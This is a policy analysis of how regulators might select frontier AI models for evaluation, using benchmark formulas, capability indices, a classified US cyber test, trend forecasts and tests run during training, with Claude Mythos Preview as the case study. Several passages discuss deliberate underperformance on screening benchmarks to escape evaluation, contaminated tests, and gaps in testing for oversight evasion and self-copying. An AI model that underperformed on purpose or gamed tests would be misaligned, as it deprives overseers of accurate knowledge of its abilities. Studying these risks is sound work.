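Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the main published design, in a study for the Joint Research Centre. They suggest six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten answer options per question
- GPQA Diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
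- MATH level 5, the hardest fifth of a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks
- small subsets of SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench, in which the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning problems

As a rough guide, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. The study's worked example uses only the first four benchmarks and 33 models. The calculation has five steps:

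1. Put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. A result then shows how far a model is above or below the others, whether the test was easy or hard.
3. Find the first principal component. With four benchmarks, each model is a point in a four-dimensional space, and the first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, this direction runs roughly from weak models to strong ones.
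4. Measure how far along that direction each model lies. This is its score.
5. Compare the score with that of a reference model, chosen by the regulator to mark the line.

The same idea underlies the observational approach to scaling laws. Once the regulator has fixed the component, means and spreads, the calculation reduces to one line:

score = 2.60p + 3.27q + 2.30m + 1.98h − 5.25

Here p, q, m and h are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, so 75% is 0.75. The table applies the formula to an invented model and to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example.

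| Benchmark | Weight | Invented model | Contribution | GPT-4o | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.75 | 1.95 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.902 | 1.79 |
| Total, minus 5.25 | | | 2.05 | | 0.98 |

With unrounded weights GPT-4o scores 0.99. The invented model is well above that, so the regulator would select it.

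The weights differ mainly because models' scores vary more on some tests than on others. Once the scores are standardised, each benchmark counts for about a quarter of the result. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that averages the four scores, and in their data the average puts the same eight models above GPT-4o.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores. The remaining 31% comes from differences between models that the component does not capture, such as a model being unusually good at one test.

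Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested the ranking's stability by removing one benchmark at a time, which changed the order of about 4% of the pairs of models. The ranking is stable enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but these changes matter for models near the cutoff. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have closed the gap.

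### Where the line goes

The method ranks models, but someone still has to choose the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. With the threshold at 2.79, the score of an early version of o1, the regulator would select two of the 33 models instead of nine and would no longer select the invented model.

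Even the original line selects different models than a compute threshold does. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but scored only 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, although Epoch AI puts a later version, V3.2-Exp, at well under half the EU's threshold. A regulator using the scores would have tested DeepSeek-V3 and skipped Llama 3.1 405B.

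To spare weak models the expensive tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues arrange the benchmarks in tiers:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% needs no further tests.
2. The others take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5. A model that scores below 40% on the former or 45% on the latter drops out.
3. The remaining models take the other benchmarks, including the costly agent tests, and get an overall score.

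The percentages are only illustrative. In the example, they remove 19 of the 33 models at the first step and three more at the second. Of the 11 that reach the last step, nine match or beat GPT-4o. The tiers therefore avoid running the most expensive tests on two-thirds of the models, without excluding any that would have passed.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose revising the benchmarks, the line and the testing instructions every six months. Each new line should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the best of the rest, so the regulator must decide which models belong in the advanced group before drawing it. As with a rising compute threshold, some models will drop out as the line rises even though they are as dangerous as before.

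### Benchmarks that have run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, which the regulator could set below 100% because the answer key is wrong for some questions.

This rule reacts slowly. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, scored 95% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval, yet neither benchmark met the rule. By May 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves suspected that HumanEval no longer separated frontier models, and they thought MMLU-Pro might be close to that point. The frontier models of 2026 are much stronger than o3-mini, so the mathematics and programming tests can show very little about which of them is ahead.

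In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-Bench Verified, the agent test it had released, had also lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The company concluded from an audit that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

The formula's maximum score is 4.90, for full marks on all four tests. A model with 95% on each would get 4.39 and one with 98% would get 4.70. With scores this close to the maximum, a few badly marked questions could change the order of the strongest models. The fixed threshold would still exclude weak models, but a regulator that wanted only the top ten would need new tests.

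### The Epoch Capabilities Index

When a regulator replaces a benchmark in the Joint Research Centre design, it has to recalculate the weights and the line, and old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. It builds on the capability score that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to measure efficiency gains, and models the result of each test as follows:

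P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (S − H)))

P is the share of questions the model gets right, S is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply P rises as S passes H. When S equals H, the model gets half the questions right.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 4, with a = 1 for both. A model with capability 2 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, while a model with capability 4 scores 98% and 50%. The hard benchmark separates the two models much more clearly, with a gap of 38 percentage points compared with 10 on the easy one.

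Nobody knows S or H in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never run on the same test, provided that enough other models were run on both tests to show how much harder one test is than the other. Hobbhahn and colleagues' method needs a score for every model on every test, so they had to estimate a few missing scores.

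The index can therefore track models over several years as old benchmarks saturate and harder ones replace them. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. These scores rank models by general ability, but they don't show how high a model must score before it can help with an attack.

The index is also imprecise at the extremes. If a model gets nearly everything right on every test it has taken, the data show only that its capability is above some level. Models with few published results, including many from small developers, are also hard to place. Like any measure of general ability, the index doesn't help with specialised biology models or models with one dangerous skill.

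### A secret test for hacking ability

The US government has chosen a measure of one dangerous skill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the order responded to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people.

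*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The definition does not include training compute.

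Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). By the end of the month, the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company submitted Astra and found the process "productive"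 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results.

The framework may also be delaying tests elsewhere. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute had tested Astra before its release.

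Outsiders can't tell how many models the order covers. David Sacks wrote in June that it was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for small updates. But the official text describes a level of ability, not an increase. If the NSA reads the text literally, the order will cover every later version of a covered model that stays above that level. If Sacks is right, it won't cover most of those versions, even if several small gains add up to a large one.

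The policy institute IAPS noted that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that it also keeps smaller companies, researchers and journalists from learning where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. She also objects that nothing requires an unclassified summary for Congress. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns.

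One advantage of a classified test as a filter is that a developer that has never seen the questions can't easily train its model to do well, or badly, on them. The EU proposal is easier to check because it relies largely on public questions, but this also makes cheating easier.

### What can go wrong with a score

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, but can only test its capabilities once there is a model to test. The developer could test a partly trained version, and the US order allows for models under development. But a low score at that stage is weak evidence that the finished model will score low, because post-training can raise the score a great deal.

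Benchmark questions also leak into training data. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which many leading models showed signs of having memorised questions from MATH, which supplies one of the proposal's four tests. A leak usually raises a model's score, so the regulator would probably end up evaluating a model that didn't need it. But if the reference model was trained on the questions, its score is too high, and the regulator could miss an equally capable model that wasn't.

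Hobbhahn and colleagues propose forbidding developers to train on the test questions and detecting violations through statistical analysis and whistleblower reports. They also suggest hidden questions, which developers could reach only through an online interface. Hidden questions are the better safeguard because nobody needs to prove what was in the training data, but they make it harder for developers to test their own models.

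Poor elicitation causes the opposite error. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last in the worked example because it kept running out of tokens before answering. It scored 7% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing gets about 25%, and its 50% on MMLU-Pro would have removed it at the first tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues knew that the test was broken and present their data only as a demonstration. The table has other strange entries. For example, the small and much older Llama 2 7B scored 73% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview. A real screening programme would need someone to investigate such results before anyone acted on them.

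The proposal guards against weak elicitation mainly by using a fixed procedure. For the question-and-answer tests, the model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples and, in most cases, takes the test three times. For agent tests, it gets a command line, a way to run Python and a tool for editing code. A determined attacker would use more than this, but Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a ranking needs only comparable conditions, not each model's best performance. The argument fails when the same conditions put some models at a disadvantage, as the token limit did with R1.

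A developer that wants to avoid evaluation could also make its model do badly on purpose, and the tiers make this easier. The invented model's developer would have to lower all four results by more than ten percentage points to bring its score of 2.05 below GPT-4o's. With the tiers, lowering only the MMLU-Pro result from 75% to 64% would exclude the model before it took the other tests.

Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score would hurt the developer's reputation, because customers use the same benchmarks to compare models. That should deter a company that sells its best model to the public, but it does little to deter one that keeps a model for internal use. Their stronger answer is that if the regulator runs the test by the same method and gets a substantially better result, the regulator's figure counts. The screening tests are cheap, so an agency could repeat them on a sample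 of the models that fell just short, as long as it had access to those models.

### The skill that the average leaves out

Even an honest and accurate general score may miss a model that is ordinary in most ways but dangerous in one. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the capability proposal, warns that a model could be below the frontier overall and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. He recommends a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for particular harms. He finds that tests for hacking are fairly mature, while those for manipulation are at an early stage.

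Prandi and colleagues measured how much of this danger ordinary benchmarks cover. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They had first checked the model's judgement against human labels on a sample of 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliability. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

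The study left out tests of coding and mathematics, and well over half of its questions came from MMLU. It therefore doesn't cover everything in Hobbhahn and colleagues' list, such as MLE-Bench, which measures some of the skills needed for AI research. But the study gives little reason to think that a higher average on exam questions lets a regulator identify who could lose control of a model.

Vanschoren's second trigger would also miss some models. To save money, he would reserve the more rigorous safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. If someone fine-tunes a weak general model for hacking but describes it as an ordinary assistant, it meets neither condition. The regulator would find it only by giving every model a cheap hacking test, including those with low general scores.

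### Whether to keep a compute threshold as well

Supporters and opponents of compute thresholds have both claimed to be protecting small developers. Sacks complained that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden start-ups, and welcomed an order that selects models by what they can do. Transformer, defending compute thresholds in late 2024, had argued that if regulators measured dangerous abilities directly instead, every new model would need expensive tests, which would be a "death knell for many startups". The other alternatives it considered, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, often can't be measured until after release.

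The two positions are partly compatible, because Transformer was defending a threshold that rises over time, while Sacks was attacking one he thought was already too low. The first tier of the Joint Research Centre design is a single benchmark that most developers run anyway, whereas Transformer assumed that measuring capability means a full evaluation for dangerous abilities. Even if all six benchmarks reached the suggested cost limit, running them would take about $6,000 and 18 days of one person's work. That is small compared with the cost of training a competitive model, but not for a student who has fine-tuned one over a weekend.

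This suggests using both training compute and measured capability. A low compute threshold, such as the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, would exempt hobbyists and most academics. Evaluators would then run benchmarks that cost little on the remaining models, and fully evaluate only those with high scores. Models trained with very large amounts of compute could go straight to the full evaluation, since there are few of them and early warning is most valuable for them. Fine-tuned copies would need separate treatment, because a cumulative count includes the original model's training compute, which puts even a slightly modified copy of a large model above the threshold.

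Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered both models above a compute threshold and models with similar capabilities. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge", but a formula like Hobbhahn and colleagues' could make it precise. The regulator would use the formula to score a model trained with roughly the threshold amount of compute, then cover every later model that matches that score.

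A rule that selects models for evaluation when they reach a reference score would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses. It would also bring back the burden on small developers that the compute threshold was supposed to prevent, because start-ups will be able to reach the score with less and less compute as training methods improve. The regulator would then have to either raise the score and leave some capable models untested, or keep it and test the start-ups' models.

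## What it takes to detect a capability jump in time

Evaluators can use a threshold to identify models that have reached a certain level of compute or capability. They also need to know when a model has reached that level sooner than expected, because governments and companies plan their defences around an expected date. If a hospital group thinks it has two years before criminals can automate attacks on its network, but it really has six months, it needs to know that it has less time to prepare.

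A capability jump is a gain in some ability that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted. Detecting one requires comparing a result with a forecast that specifies the ability, the trend it extends and the range of results that would be unsurprising. Without that range, any result above the trend line looks like a jump, and about half of all results fall above it.

### A worked example

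Suppose an agency gives the same hacking test to six leading models, one every three months. They complete 20%, 25%, 27%, 34%, 36% and 41% of the tasks. The agency forecasts the seventh score as follows:

1. It fits the straight line that comes closest to the six scores. The line rises by 4.14 percentage points a quarter and reaches 45% at the seventh model.
2. It measures the scatter, or how far the scores typically lie from the line, which is 1.13 points.
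3. It calculates a margin on either side of the forecast.

margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d² / Q)

In this formula, s is the scatter, n is the number of earlier models, d is the number of quarters between the new model's date and the middle of the earlier dates (3.5), and Q is the sum of the earlier dates' squared distances from that middle (17.5). The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and is larger when there are few data points. For a 95% range and six models, it is 2.78. Under the square root, the 1 allows for scatter in the new score, 1/n for error in the line's height, and the last term for error in its slope, which matters more the further ahead the agency forecasts.

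2.78 × 1.13 × √(1 + 0.17 + 0.70) ≈ 4.3

The range is therefore 40.7% to 49.3%. A seventh model that scores 48% is a little better than expected, but only a score above the range, such as 52%, counts as a jump. That score is seven points above the forecast, and the old trend would have taken about five more months to reach it.

A common shortcut is to allow twice the scatter on either side, which gives a range of 42.7% to 47.3%. An agency that did this would wrongly call 48% a jump, because the range leaves out the uncertainty in a line fitted to only six scores.

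### False alarms and missed jumps

With fewer models, the correct range becomes very wide. If the agency had only the last four scores, its forecast would hardly change (45.5%), but the range would run from 35.6% to 55.4%, and even a score of 52% wouldn't count as a jump. Frontier trends are this short in practice; Anthropic fitted the one it used to judge Mythos Preview to eight models.

Noise in the new score can cause a false alarm. If testers short of time run only 100 randomly chosen tasks, luck will typically move the score by about five points. A model exactly on trend would then have nearly a one in five chance of scoring above 49.3%.

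A change in test setup can distort a comparison between models more than noise does. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got 33% on SWE-Bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold got 62% with the same model. An agency that tested one model with the simple scaffold and the next with the better one could record a 29-point gain even if the two models were equally capable.

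Tracking many abilities also produces false alarms. A 95% range leaves a 2.5% chance that a model on trend will score above it. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The agency can correct for this by widening each range, but in the worked example the margin would have to grow from 4.3 points to about 10.5, and the agency would then miss the model that scored 52%.

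Finally, whether a result looks like a jump depends on the scale. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, and a large step in score can be a small one in capability. Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and fastest around 50%. A series of models that improves by equal steps might score 2%, 5%, 12% and 27%. A straight line fitted to those scores predicts 32% for the next model. That model then scores 50%, even though its underlying ability grew by the same amount as before. Pimpale and colleagues avoid this error by fitting an S-shaped curve.

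### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public, largely because of its hacking skills. Several groups had trends to compare it with.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

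The gap was too large to come from a small error in the trend. AISI estimates the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. If that model was on trend, a model on trend in April 2026 would have a horizon of just under half an hour by the slower estimate and about 40 minutes by the faster one. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Removing any single model from the data leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

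The size of the jump is much less certain. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the test can't show at what task length Mythos Preview starts to fail. If the six long tasks are easier for AI than other tasks of that length, every strong model would look better than it is. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and few of those were among the longest. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

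A second cyber series agrees with AISI's, though the two share some data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's, into a cyber-only version of the capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

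The same model looked unremarkable on general ability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, cited a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam and called the model "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch index. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for it, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an outside estimate of about 161. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, so a model on that trend would score about 161 a year later.

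Anthropic used its own version of the index and came to a different conclusion. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company's models' scores had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a later Anthropic statement that put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. At that rate, the model was about five months ahead of the trend.

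Both verdicts were based on the same data. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that the outside estimate was Anthropic's figure converted to Epoch AI's scale. The verdicts most likely differed because the two sides compared Mythos Preview with different models. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the index, so a model could be far ahead of Anthropic's own trend and roughly level with the industry's. Marcus was therefore right about the trend he chose, but that trend did not measure hacking. His stronger objection is that a widely shared software chart counted a task as done at 50% success, which is little evidence of reliability. AISI's 80% standard partly addresses this objection.

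Progress after Mythos Preview looks more like a return to the old pace than the start of a faster one. Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above Anthropic's earlier trend, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic judged Mythos 5, released in June, to be on the expected trend in AI research and only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. Todd thinks an unusually large training run is a plausible cause of the jump, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. A run that large would make gains arrive sooner, but the company couldn't keep repeating them at the same rate.

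Evaluators need several more models after a jump to tell whether it was a single jump or a lasting change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its general index to April 2024, but its data include a model from November 2025, so the analysis came at least a year and a half after the change.

### What each measure would have shown, and when

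| Measure | What it would have shown about Mythos Preview | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A very large run, if the rough estimate of 10^27 FLOP is right | Before training began, probably in the second half of 2025 |
| General index, all developers | Roughly on trend | April 2026, as an outside estimate |
| General index, Anthropic's models only | About five months ahead | Published in April 2026, though Anthropic could have calculated it earlier |
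| AISI's cyber series | Far above both earlier trends | Published in May 2026, though AISI tested the model before its release |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | About seven months ahead | June 2026 |

Compute would have given the earliest warning by several months. The date in the table assumes that training took the usual two to six months and ended shortly before 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model widely. But only Anthropic and anyone it told knew how much compute was used. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models. A regulator who knew the figure would have had good reason to plan a full evaluation, but no reason to expect a jump in hacking rather than in biology or in no particular area.

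The general index would have been little use for detecting a jump even if its score for Mythos Preview had been exact. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range covers about six months of progress, as much as the jump Anthropic thought it saw. Anthropic's own error bars for Mythos Preview were also large, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely.

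Only the cyber series indicated the right danger, and it was the slowest to reach the public, appearing more than a month after the partners got access. AISI compared its results with those of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software work. On those software tasks, which test a closely related skill, adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

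### Forecasts published in advance

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict what future AI agents would be able to do. In their main method, they extended the trend in leading models' Elo ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two chatbots' answers. They then used a curve fitted to existing models to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

Six versions of the approach were tested on 38 models by fitting them to older models and predicting newer ones. The main method, which uses the release date and Elo, had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Starting from training compute instead of the release date raised the error to 19.7 points. With a combined benchmark score in place of Elo, the errors were 8.2 points from the date and 10.5 from compute. The date worked better in both cases, probably because it also reflects improvements in training methods, though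 there were few frontier models to test on.

In February 2025, researchers forecast that by January 2026 models would score 55% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available one. They expected a model to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029.

Models improved faster than forecast. According to *Cybench*, a page of notes on the benchmark, Anthropic measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and 100% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. But Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges. If Opus 4.6 had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%, so the forecast range for reaching 90% may still be right. The January forecast looks too low even so, since Opus 4.5's 89% on 35 challenges means at least 78% on all 40. TakeoverBench, which tracks results from another source, lists 55% for Claude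 Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, much closer to what Pimpale and colleagues expected. They had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they fitted the method mostly to models from before reasoning training.

With a forecast made a year in advance, evaluators could have seen that hacking ability was higher than predicted before Mythos Preview appeared. They couldn't have identified Mythos Preview itself as a jump, because it also scored 100% and the test couldn't measure any further improvement.

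The other trends in this case were weaker as forecasts because nobody had published them beforehand. AISI made its February estimate internally and released it in May. Anthropic introduced its index with Mythos Preview and tried three starting points for the faster period. Anthropic partly made up for this by recalculating the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model would have looked like a break in the trend.

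Publishing a forecast, with its test settings and range, before a model finishes training takes little work. Pimpale and colleagues needed only public ratings, release dates and runs of 17 models for theirs. It is harder to make the range narrow enough to be useful while still reflecting the real uncertainty. Their range for when models would reach expert level on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost no result could have counted as a surprise.

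### Tests before training ends

A developer can save a copy of a model partway through training and test it. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed running these tests more often as a model approaches the previous frontier. A developer with a new method would first check it at a small scale, such as 10^19 FLOP. After 10^22 FLOP, the tests would come at ever shorter intervals, and training would stop automatically if the results showed a statistically significant break in the trend.

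That is still a proposal, but Anthropic has acted on early signs. It reports that indications during training suggested Mythos Preview would be very capable, so for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely.

Early tests can also understate what a model will be able to do. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version released to partners was much stronger. AISI also got better results from a later version, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. A high score on a partly trained model is still a good reason to prepare, but a low score offers little reassurance, and Hillebrandt himself notes that some abilities appear late.

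The cost of testing a model during training depends mainly on whether training has to stop. Pausing a cluster of 200,000 H100s would cost about $400,000 an hour, or nearly $10 million a day, at Todd's figure of $2 an hour to rent each one. Testing a saved copy while training continues avoids most of that expense. It seems sensible to test saved copies routinely and pause training only when results are already alarming.

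### A separate series for each dangerous ability

AISI has done the most to detect capability jumps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems over two years, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. For Mythos Preview, the cyber series showed the jump but the general index did not.

Even "hacking" may be too broad a category for detecting a jump. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw in software from building an attack that exploits it, and its evidence for a jump is mostly about building attacks. For finding flaws, it could not identify a suitable benchmark on which the best models still had much room to improve. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl,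 a heavily checked piece of software. Older AI tools had already searched the code, so the model may have had little left to find.

A trend in one field is also weak evidence about another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found clear speed-ups on several measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. That would include much laboratory work. Detecting a jump in biological ability therefore requires biological tests, run on successive models.

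This requirement conflicts with tiered schemes such as Vanschoren's because they could leave a series of safety tests with too few earlier scores to show a trend. Testers could run a short, fixed version of each test on every leading model, and run the full version only on those that pass the capability threshold.

Most of the work goes into the tasks. Experts have to write them, other experts have to be timed on them, and harder ones have to be added as models improve. If three experts each attempt ten 12-hour tasks, the timing alone takes 360 hours. For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest also recording the probability a model gives to the right answer, which takes little extra work and follows compute more closely than the score does.

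### Models that do too well for their compute

Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that score too high for their declared compute, to check for false reporting. The same check could find models whose compute was reported accurately but that are unusually efficient.

An agency could estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does, and compare the result with the developer's figure. Since such estimates are usually within a factor of five, the agency might flag only models whose estimated compute is more than five times the declared amount. For example, it would flag a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP that scored like an ordinary model trained with 4 × 10^25.

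Erben and colleagues only propose the check, and its comparison group would need frequent updating. If training efficiency triples each year, a comparison group that is 18 months old makes an ordinary new model look about five times more efficient than expected. Reasoning models would also trigger the flag unless the agency compared them only with one another. The calculation takes almost no work once the agency has the scores, but it also requires developers to declare their training compute, which they mostly keep secret.

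The check can also help explain a jump. If a model is ahead of the trend over time but about as capable as expected for its training compute, the likely cause is a large training run, which few other developers can afford to copy soon. If it is also more capable than expected for its compute, the developer has probably found a better method or better data, and smaller developers may catch up quickly. Mythos Preview's jump could be due to a large training run, but outsiders can't be sure without knowing how much compute was used.

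### New tests after changes, and access before internal use

AISI concluded from the two versions of Mythos Preview that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release. Testers therefore have to repeat their tests after major post-training and when a better scaffold or a much larger inference budget becomes available.

Keeping a test comparable conflicts with finding out what a model can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its trend series, and says this understates their ability. In its simulated network attacks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. Using both limits solves most of the problem, because the fixed one shows whether the model has changed and the generous one gives a better idea of what an attacker could do. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would use a billion tokens and cost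 $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

The tests also have to come early enough. In April, outsiders learned from AISI that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, as reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic's staff had been using versions of the model widely since 24 February, six weeks before its limited release on 7 April. If the later US framework had already applied, its 30 days of government access before release to partners would have begun around 8 March, almost two weeks after wide internal use started.

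Anthropic's 24-hour review was meant to guard against the model doing damage inside a company, for example by breaking into its systems or taking unauthorised actions. The model passed, but the review was internal, and one day is too short for most tests of dangerous abilities. Several outside groups, including METR, Epoch AI and government bodies, tested the model before release, though Anthropic says that time severely limited one set of outside tests on AI research.

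Giving testers earlier access would delay the developer somewhat and create a security risk, because more people could reach an unreleased model. The delay could be short if the testers already had their tasks, forecasts and accounts ready.

### A combined procedure

For the largest training runs, an agency could put these steps in order:

1. When a developer reports a planned run, the agency publishes a forecast for each dangerous ability. It makes one forecast from the expected date and another from the planned compute.
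2. During training, the developer runs short tests on saved copies. It tells the agency if a partly trained model already scores above the range forecast for the finished one.
3. Before wide internal use, outside testers run the same tests at the fixed setting and a generous one. If a result is above the range, staff wait for a full evaluation of that ability.
4. After a major update or a large improvement in tools, the testers repeat the third step.

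There are too many smaller models for this. In the earlier screening example, 10 of 200 new models were dangerous, and an agency caught 8 of them by fully evaluating the 20 trained with the most compute. Suppose the agency now gives the other 180 a cheap hacking test and fully evaluates any that do unusually well for their compute. Five do, and one of them is dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
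|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by compute | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Added by the cheap test | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Not selected | 1 | 174 | 175 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Using training compute and the second test together, the agency catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models with 25 full evaluations. With compute alone, it needs 40 to catch the same number. The second test misses one of the two dangerous models it could have found, but it is still useful because it measures something that training compute doesn't show.

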